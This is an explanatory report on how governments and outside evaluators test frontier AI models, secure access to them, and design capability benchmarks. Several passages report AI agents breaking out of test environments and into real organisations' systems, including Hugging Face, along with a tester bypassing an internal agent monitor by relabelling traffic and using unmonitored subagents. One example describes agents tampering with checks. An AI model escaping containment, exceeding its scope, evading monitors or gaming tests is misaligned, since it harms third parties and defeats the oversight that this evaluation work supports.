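# Evaluating Risks from Advanced AI and Using the Results in Regulation

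## What evaluation and assurance mean, and who does them

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do and what people can make it do. Companies that develop advanced AI test their own models. Since 2023 a growing number of governments have tested them too, through specialist bodies that were mostly first called AI safety institutes. The work centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. It deals mainly with severe harms: help for people planning chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways humans cannot easily oversee. Most of the institutes cannot order a company to do anything. Their findings can bind companies or others only through a regulator, a public body with legal power to demand information, impose conditions or penalise.

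### From a test score to a claim of safety

Assurance is the wider work of gathering and weighing evidence so that others can justifiably rely on a claim about an AI system. An evaluation supplies one piece of that evidence. Suppose a developer sets a new model 50 hacking exercises and the model solves 10. That is a result, and nobody need dispute it. "This model is safe to release" is a claim, and getting there from 10 out of 50 takes a good deal more:

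- The exercises have to resemble the attacks that matter. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's testers report that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area cannot settle how much help a model would give in another.
- The testers have to have got the best out of the model. An attacker with better prompts, better tools or some extra training of the model may do better than 10.
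- Somebody has to have decided beforehand how many solved exercises would be too many, and why.
- If the claim leans on safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help, somebody has to have tried to break them.
- Somebody without a stake in the release has to have looked at all this.

Any of these can fail even when the score is correct. In *Early lessons*, written before February 2025, the British institute (UK AISI) judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Testing has improved a lot since then, but the institute is still far from certifying any system as safe. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the Prime Minister on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees "significant limitations" in current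 safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A good evaluation report on this year's model is therefore weak evidence for any claim about next year's model.

### What exactly is under test

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus whatever a developer or user has built around it, such as instructions, filters, account checks and tools. Testers use the term "scaffolding" for the surrounding software that, for example, gives the model access to the internet or to files, or queries it repeatedly and processes its outputs. A model with enough scaffolding becomes an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The same model may fail a task in a chat window but complete it as an agent.

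An evaluation result holds for one configuration of a model, and it can go out of date even if no one retrains the model. The AI Security Institute lists changes that should prompt a new test, including a new web search tool, extra training for a particular field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also lists developments outside the company, such as the publication of a better agent framework or a new way around safeguards, which can make an existing model more dangerous.

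Tests also differ in what they measure, and readers can easily mistake one kind for another. A capability test measures the most a model can do when testers work hard to make it succeed. They may have to get past its safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer scores as badly as one that cannot. A safeguard test measures how hard a hostile user has to work to get forbidden help. A propensity test measures what a model does when it has a choice and nobody is steering it toward one option. For example, testers might ask an agent to make a program pass its checks, leave the checks open to editing, and see whether it repairs the program or tampers with the checks.

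Which of these matters most depends on the model and how its developer releases it. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack needs no safeguard against planning one. If it can, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. Safeguards do little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it. The AI Security Institute recently reported on its home page that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, safeguards on closed models delay attackers' access to a given level of hacking skill by perhaps half a year. Propensity tests matter more as agents do more work unattended, because an agent can then cause harm without a malicious user.

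### Why governments built their own testers

The United Kingdom moved first, setting up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Japan's Cabinet Office traces both the British and American institutes to that summit, and says the American and Japanese institutes were established in February 2024. Canada and Singapore had followed by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published soon afterwards on the OECD's AI policy site.

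There are several reasons not to leave testing to AI companies, even though they know their models best. A company has a conflict of interest and might present its results too favourably. An independent tester also chooses for itself which risks to look for, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge of weapons and of the people who want them, which only some government bodies may handle. According to the OECD essay, developers' own tests followed no common standard of quality. Governments also wanted to know what was coming, and the institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

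At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union announced a network of AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had been part of the Seoul announcement, were not members. The members exchange methods and run joint tests.

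In 2025, the British and American bodies and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In June, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within the federal standards agency NIST, according to the US Department of Commerce. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Japan and Australia have kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

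The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official explanation that the new name suits the group's "evolving priorities" and the pace of the technology. Members do seem to want somewhat different things from the Network. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute stressed shared understanding and confident adoption across borders, while NIST (2026) promised that the American centre would use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. By July 2026, when members met in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presented third-party evaluators, testers that are neither a model's developer nor its customer, as crucial to "trusted adoption of advanced AI". Measurement is a more modest goal than safety,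 since ten governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release. It is also something the institutes can deliver.

### Who hosts the institutes and what they may do

The members differ greatly. Australia's AI Safety Institute, in *About us*, describes itself as part of an ordinary government department, with in-house specialists and agreements with frontier developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) is closer to a joint venture of 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls it a "virtual organization" and says its many layers make quick decisions difficult. The institute has published guides and an open-source testing tool, but as of March 2026 it was only starting to build the means to test other organisations' models itself. It lists its roles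 as supporting the government, serving as Japan's hub for AI safety and helping to build international consensus, and does not include enforcing rules against companies.

By contrast, the American centre has a broad testing programme. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit covering American and foreign systems, and the centre has already assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Less is on record in English about South Korea. Akinai Kanehiro's news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) covers the first joint technical workshop of the Japanese and South Korean institutes, held that October. According to the report, the Korean side presented work on model evaluation and on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

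The table shows the ten members and India, which is outside the Network but hosted its February 2026 meeting. "Not verified" marks a point to confirm with the body concerned before relying on it.

| Member | Body and host | Does it test models itself? | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australia’s AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Yes, by remit | None in its stated remit; supports regulators that apply existing law |
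| Canada | AI safety institute, in existence by mid-2024; host not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Yes, by remit, through its AI Safety Unit | Yes: can demand information and impose sanctions under the AI Act |
| France | No dedicated body by mid-2024; present body and host not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, with its secretariat in IPA, an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | In-house testing still at an early stage in March 2026 | None among its stated roles |
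| Kenya | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| South Korea | AI safety institute; host not verified | Presented model evaluation work in October 2026; extent not verified | Not verified |
| Singapore | AI safety institute, in existence by mid-2024; host not verified | Singapore holds an international red-teaming challenge; the institute's own testing not verified | Not verified |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Yes, before and after release | None to compel access |
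| United States | CAISSI, in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce | Yes; leads unclassified evaluations | None in its published remit; agreements with developers are voluntary |
| India (not a member) | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |

### Those who can measure and those who can act

The ability to measure a risk and the power to act on it usually belong to different organisations. UK AISI, for example, has some of the strongest testers in any government, but it depends on developers' permission to see models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts how, in September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, and Japan Today's *UK retains early access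 to test latest US AI models* reported that the British AI minister had confirmed it would continue. In the meantime, British law had given the institute no other way to get the models.

The institute's powers have not changed, though government funding is growing. In October the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". At the end of November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It also cited another £500 million in the Budget for a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

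Australia relies on laws that apply to all technologies, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. The regulators that enforce them have the opposite problem, because they can act against a company but do not usually deal with questions such as whether a new model can run a fraud from start to finish. The institute's remit therefore includes supplying them with technical information. Japan's institute likewise plans to give technical support to government investigations under the country's AI Act, on matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement.

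The EU's AI Office is the exception, since it is meant to do both. It has the power to compel, which UK AISI lacks, but it had less than a third as many staff. In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute put the AI Office's staff at about 60, the same as the American centre's, compared with about 200 at UK AISI and 30 at the Japanese institute itself. These totals are rough and include people who never test a model. Japan's Cabinet Office counts about 90 specialists among UK AISI's staff.

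Keeping testing separate from enforcement has some merit. UK AISI describes an independent tester as a "constructive partner" to developers, and a company may well show more to a partner than to an inspector who could fine it. The drawback is that the company, or a foreign government with influence over it, can end the partnership. Seventeen days may be long enough for a model to be released without the British test.

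### The chain from access to decision

Where the tester and the regulator are different bodies, a finding has to travel between them, and even inside a single office it has to get from a laboratory result to a legal decision. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. An evaluator obtains access to the model, preferably before release, and settles with the developer what it may examine and what it may publish.
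2. The evaluator designs the test, working back from a specific way in which harm could come about to a capability that testers can measure.
3. The testers run it and try to draw out the model's full ability. With an AI agent they also have to contain it, so that the test itself does no damage.
4. They check whether the result deserves belief: whether the tasks measured the right thing, whether the scoring was sound, and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.
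5. Analysts turn the result into a judgement about risk. They set it beside the safeguards, the likely users and a threshold, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which some action is due.
6. Evaluators in other countries compare the result with their own, which works only if the methods match closely enough.
7. The finding goes to a regulator in a form that can serve as evidence, and the regulator decides whether to do nothing, demand more information, impose conditions or penalise.

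## Choosing an evaluator and securing access to the model

The developer, a state institute, a private firm or a non-profit can carry out an evaluation. They differ in skill, independence, cost and how well they keep secrets, and a developer will give some of them more access to its systems than others. Anyone commissioning an evaluation therefore has to decide at the same time who will do it and what access they will need.

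### Who can do the testing

A developer's own staff know the model best and already hold the logs and training records. Using them as evaluators creates no new risk of a leak and is the cheapest option. But staff can overlook faults in systems they built themselves, even when they have strong reasons to find them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into the live systems of outside organisations during the company's own cyber tests, and Anthropic did not notice at first.

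State institutes have no product to sell and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government on lower pay than industry offers, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests of unreleased models. But taxpayers bear the cost, and an institute is exposed to the politics of its own government and of others.

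Private firms are the most numerous. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market. Buyers have little information for choosing among firms. The government found the quality of services unclear, and no AI assurance certificate came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

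Among non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has some of the deepest access to models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Such organisations find it harder to keep information secret. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key to public models, and later methodically probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models has to expect more attempts.

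The choice of evaluator should depend on what is being tested. A state institute is the natural choice for testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and a specialist firm for testing a hospital's chatbot. To learn whether a developer keeps its own AI agents under control, a commissioner needs an evaluator to which the developer will grant internal access, and so far these have mostly been non-profits.

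### When the developer picks and pays

An assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to soften its findings. It can do this without lying, by testing fewer things, accepting a refusal of access without protest, or putting the worst result in a cautious sentence near the end of its report. The developer can also choose to commission reviews only when it expects good results. A non-profit that takes no fee still has some of the same incentive to soften its findings, because it needs the developer to invite it back.

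Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that car makers and drug companies are not allowed to certify their own products, while AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. State institutes also test models, so "entirely" is an overstatement, but the institutes in London and Washington need the developer's consent.

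One remedy is to vouch for the assessors. The UK government considered three ways of doing this:

- Professional certification or registration would cover individuals, as it does in law or dentistry.
- Process certification would put a quality mark on a particular procedure, such as a bias audit.
- Accreditation would cover whole firms, with UKAS checking that they work competently, impartially and consistently.

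It chose to start by certifying individuals and judged the market too immature for certifying firms or procedures. Few technical standards exist for assessing either, and a certificate might suggest a consensus that experts have not reached. Certification is also slow, taking six months to a year on average under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products. At that pace, a method for testing frontier models could be several models out of date by the time it is certified.

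A consortium is now doing the preparatory work, starting with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information they need from customers. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the computing institute BCS leads on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lead on measurement. The roadmap also created an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to pay for new ways of assuring highly capable systems. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million, a fraction of what METR alone raised in six months.

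Cavanaugh and Camilleri want accreditation to start sooner, with UK AISI helping to set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical national infrastructure and UKAS certifying the firms that meet them. This partly addresses the government's concern about the lack of standards, because requirements for one kind of evaluation are easier to write than a standard for the whole market. The proposal would need a political decision to widen UK AISI's remit.

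If auditors are only accredited, a developer can still choose the most accommodating one. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore propose that the US Congress set up a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would fund the system and help new auditors enter the market. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight to testing by a federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of agencies.

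Neutral assignment directly addresses the conflict of interest, but I expect the scheme's design to cause two problems. Joining is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can stay out. And the clearinghouse would answer to the same government whose growing partisanship the proposal is meant to work around. The scheme also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and Charnock and colleagues say that few organisations are qualified for the most demanding work.

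### Singapore's trial of outside testing

Singapore has tried matching testers with customers, though for ordinary business applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the country's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the 17 served internal users, and most kept a human in the loop.

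The rules required an outside tester, an application that was live or about to be, and technical tests of the whole application. Paperwork checks and tests of the underlying model alone did not count. The AI Verify Foundation reasoned that a model that performs well by itself can fail once someone connects it to a hospital's records and procedures.

Participants found it hard even to decide what to test. Nobody had a ready-made dataset that fitted the job, so they rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check outward-facing applications for harmful content. Most built their own datasets, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of rare cases. They scored the answers mainly with human reviewers and with other language models acting as judges. The language models are cheaper at scale, but their scores need careful checking against human judgement. The foundation also advised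 testers to look at intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final output, and said this was necessary for AI agents.

The pilot shows that outside firms can test real applications within a few months when a public body matches them with customers. It offers little evidence on whether such firms could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or resist pressure from a developer that disliked the result. Participants asked for an accreditation framework, which suggests that both customers and testers find the current market hard to judge.

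### Grades of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the public interface, as any customer can. This is enough to try to break safeguards, but often not enough to measure the model's full ability. A developer may also let the evaluator use an unreleased version through an interface. Most third-party tests of frontier models have worked this way, according to Charnock and colleagues.

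The next level of access is a version of the model without safeguards, which capability tests often need. Some evaluators can also retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. Mistakes and thefts can do more harm at this level. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Technical controls can reduce the risk of theft. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an evaluator can run tests without taking the model away.

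Evaluators can use internal documents and logs to learn about the company as well as the model, such as which of its own AI agents it monitors and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. METR has sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about this and used the answers in a public report. But a developer's figures can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic. Yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests during which its models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

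### Evaluators inside the company

The highest grade, which Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, puts evaluators in the developer's offices with access much like an employee's. They argue that it allows deeper access under tighter physical security, lets evaluators assess risks that depend on internal systems, and makes it easier to follow up on surprising findings. It can also uncover weaknesses before they cause an incident and speed up the investigation if one happens.

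Their best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. Changing one software setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different product, so the monitors ignored it. The monitors also missed "subagents", the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the second fault within a day. An evaluator outside the company would have had little chance of finding either fault.

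The second engagement, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help, but the models were often unreliable. They could not query the model involved, and the transcripts were missing an estimated 10% of the agents' activity. In October, after the paper appeared, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had again found new vulnerabilities.

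Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to answer before they start.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; whether models behave as intended during training and use | All of these as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, on a par with staff who do similar work; the developer gives reasons for any refusal |
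| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | If they cannot stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
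| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears of serious concerns? | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board or similar body, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; in time, a government body if these fail |

Developers worry most about trade secrets, embarrassing discoveries and the staff time involved. The proposal would protect trade secrets with supervised workspaces and company-owned laptops, and limit staff time with standard contracts and a single contact person. It makes no real concession on embarrassing discoveries, since the purpose of an evaluation is to find problems.

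A harder problem is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years tend to grow close to them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work elsewhere should periodically review the embedded evaluators' findings. US nuclear regulation is a precedent for a permanent presence. Every plant has at least two resident inspectors, but they have legal authority, while embedded AI evaluators still need the company's permission to be there. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised ongoing access.

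### What an access agreement has to settle

The first formal American agreements were memoranda of understanding that the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement gave no minimum testing time and did not mention a right to publish.

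An evaluator that receives a model two days before launch can do little with it, so the agreement should first specify how long the evaluator will have. It should also state which version the evaluator will test and which later changes entitle the evaluator to a new test. Both sides can agree in advance which incidents will trigger an investigation, although the evaluator will usually depend on the developer to report them.

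Staff clearance covers who may see the model and where they may work next. Vetting takes time, so it has to start well before the model is ready. Cooling-off periods can stop an evaluator from taking a developer's secrets to a rival and can remove the temptation to be lenient with a future employer. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Such rules are harder to impose in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and many of them have already worked for a developer.

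Confidentiality terms set out what evaluators can copy, how long they can keep their notes and what happens if a court demands them. A US court, for example, once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. The developer should also promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and the agreement should leave whistleblowing rights intact.

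The right to publish matters most for independence. A developer can fairly remove security details and trade secrets, but not findings it merely dislikes. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether any cuts affect their conclusions. Practice has fallen short of this. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of its scope and terms. Some agreements might even include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings altogether. A commissioner should refuse such a clause if the result is meant to reassure anyone else.

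### The interruption of British access in 2026

In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House was dictating which companies could use the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

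On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover that week's models. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

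*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. An official told Politico that this was policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The stated reason did not concern the quality or conduct of the British testers.

Some outside testing continued. METR, an American organisation, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day, and anyone can test a model through the public interface once it is released. The British institute stood to lose the chance to test before release, when the developer can still change the model in response to findings.

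On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The disruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It lasted at least a month if counted from the first report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

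### Voluntary or compulsory access

Most of the in-depth access described above was voluntary. Developers agreed to hand over models without safeguards, answer METR's questionnaire and give evaluators desks. A law might secure only a login and some documents, but in other industries the law requires close inspection. US nuclear plants, large banks and meat plants all have inspectors on site by law. Voluntary access can also end for reasons that neither the tester nor the developer controls, as it did in September.

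Compulsion would also treat companies more equally. Charnock and colleagues note that under a voluntary system, a developer that invites evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids. The usual objection is that companies will keep fewer records and share less if the law punishes what evaluators find. This objection is a reason to draft the law carefully, for instance by protecting honest disclosure, but it does not address companies that refuse to share anything.

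The September episode is weaker support than it seems for a new law giving UK AISI a right to access models, though it is often cited for that purpose. The obstacle was a request from the developers' own government, which a British law would not have removed. OpenAI and Anthropic could have met both a British legal duty and the American request by launching later in Britain. In that situation, a government's leverage depends on how much a company wants access to its market. The EU already has legal power to demand access to models, and its market is much larger than Britain's.

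A legal right of access would help a British institute most when the developer itself decides to refuse. Protecting against another government's veto requires an agreement with that government, such as one that lets both countries test at the same time.

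## Designing and running a capability test

The quickest way to find out what a model can do is to give it a few hundred tasks and let software mark the answers. The main international guide to this method is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026 for third-party evaluators. It builds on an American text, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

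Both guides are voluntary, and the American one, NIST AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre now called CAISSI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The centre's news list on the NIST website contained no final version in early December, so a contract that cites NIST AI 800-2 should name the January draft.

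A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a rule for scoring them. The Network's guide covers existing benchmarks, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results. It also leaves out safeguard tests, agent tests, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. NIST has a separate draft on uplift open for comment until 22 February 2027. The Network considers automated tests particularly useful for screening, alongside periodic human review.

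### Purpose, construct and benchmark

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new model can find security flaws in software, because such a model would help attackers who lack the skill. The ministry should first write down why it wants the test, since the purpose affects how the test should be run. Ranking two models requires testing them under identical conditions, but judging how dangerous one model is requires getting its best performance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, that evaluators with limited resources should ask which decision the result will inform and which results would change it. The ministry does not need to pay for the test if it would tell hospitals to patch their software faster whatever the score.

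The Network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down their planned experiments, and even draft the report, and get both approved before they receive the model. This makes it harder for them to pick whichever measure gives the most convenient result.

The next step is to define the construct, the ability that the test is supposed to measure. "Cyber skill" is too vague to score. A workable definition might be the ability to decide whether one function of up to 200 lines contains a security flaw and, if so, to locate it and explain how an attacker could use it. The definition should list what it leaves out, such as carrying out the attack. It should also separate the skills involved, because a model may be good at locating flaws and bad at explaining them, and a combined score would hide that.

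Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. NIST points out that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the underlying benchmark measures. In the ministry's case, perhaps all the flawed functions came from student exercises and all the sound ones from professional projects. A model could then score well just by recognising amateur code. Someone has to read the test items to find such a problem, because it would not be apparent from the benchmark's name.

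External validity is the degree to which results hold outside the test. A model may find the flaw in an isolated function, yet fail when it has to search a program of ten thousand functions. A test that used only isolated functions would still measure the construct correctly, but it would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

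Once the construct is settled, the evaluator can look for existing benchmarks. Two free toolkits, Inspect and Moonshot, come with many of them. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes Inspect, which the institute published in May 2024 and which has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. METR built its own platform on Inspect, and the evaluator Apollo Research gave up its in-house framework after trying Inspect for three months. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, includes many public benchmarks. A benchmark that comes with a toolkit may not measure the chosen construct. For each candidate, the Network wants evaluators to record whether it measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome of interest.

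A benchmark can measure the intended capability and still be useless for comparing the latest models. It is saturated when scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. If every leading model scores 97%, the remaining 3% may be mistakes in the answer key. A benchmark on which every model scores 2% is no more useful. Human scores help in judging a test's difficulty, since 10% could be a strong result if professionals get 12%. But the human group has to be large enough for its average to be reliable.

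Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. For example, a model may remember a software flaw published in 2023 from the many write-ups online, without being able to find a new one. The American centre, then still CAISI, found a possible case of contamination when it assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The developer placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a software engineering benchmark that the centre had built and considered uncontaminated, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Contamination of the developer's tests would explain the gap, but so would a difference in the kinds of task the two sets of tests contained.

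The best protection is to keep the test items private. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data they cannot have seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with models that process images as well as text, so it would not yet help the ministry (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). But outsiders cannot check private items. Canada's institute suggests a compromise, which UK AISI also summarises, of publishing a test's purpose and method in full and withholding only details that would help attackers or contaminate later tests.

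### The protocol

The test protocol covers which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. The Network's three aims for the protocol are comparability, external validity and cost control.

Scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference between the models. Every model should always be scored the same way, but the prompts can differ, because one model may do better with a worked example in the prompt while another copies the example and gets the answer wrong. To find out which model its staff should use with a standard prompt, the ministry should keep the prompt fixed. To find out what an attacker could get out of each model, it should tune the prompt for each one separately, with about the same effort each time.

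Several settings can change the score and belong in the report:

- Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Even at zero the answers can vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests.
- Reasoning effort is the amount of working a model does before it answers. More usually improves the score and costs more.
- The provider matters because companies can run the same model with different limits on input length, or with less precise arithmetic to save money.
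- Safeguards can be on or off. If testers tried to get round them, the report should say how and with what effect.

An evaluator with a small budget can include more test items only by making fewer attempts at each. The Network has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test still count as good practice.

### Elicitation on separate data

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. The ministry's testers might tell the model to trace every input through the function before answering, or correct an answer format that it keeps getting wrong. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would. A careless test can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is.

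Elicitation can also make a score too high. Imagine that testers try 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and that all the prompts are equally good, with a true success rate of 70%. By luck alone, the best of them could easily score 80%. If the testers report that score, they are reporting their luck. They may also fit the prompt to the items without meaning to, for instance by adding a hint about a type of flaw that happens to appear in six of them. The Network calls tuning and scoring on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

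| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final score only, after tuning has ended |

With a benchmark of 1,000 functions, the ministry could use 5 for exploration, 795 for tuning and 200 for the final score. Nobody should look at the 200 until the tuning is over.

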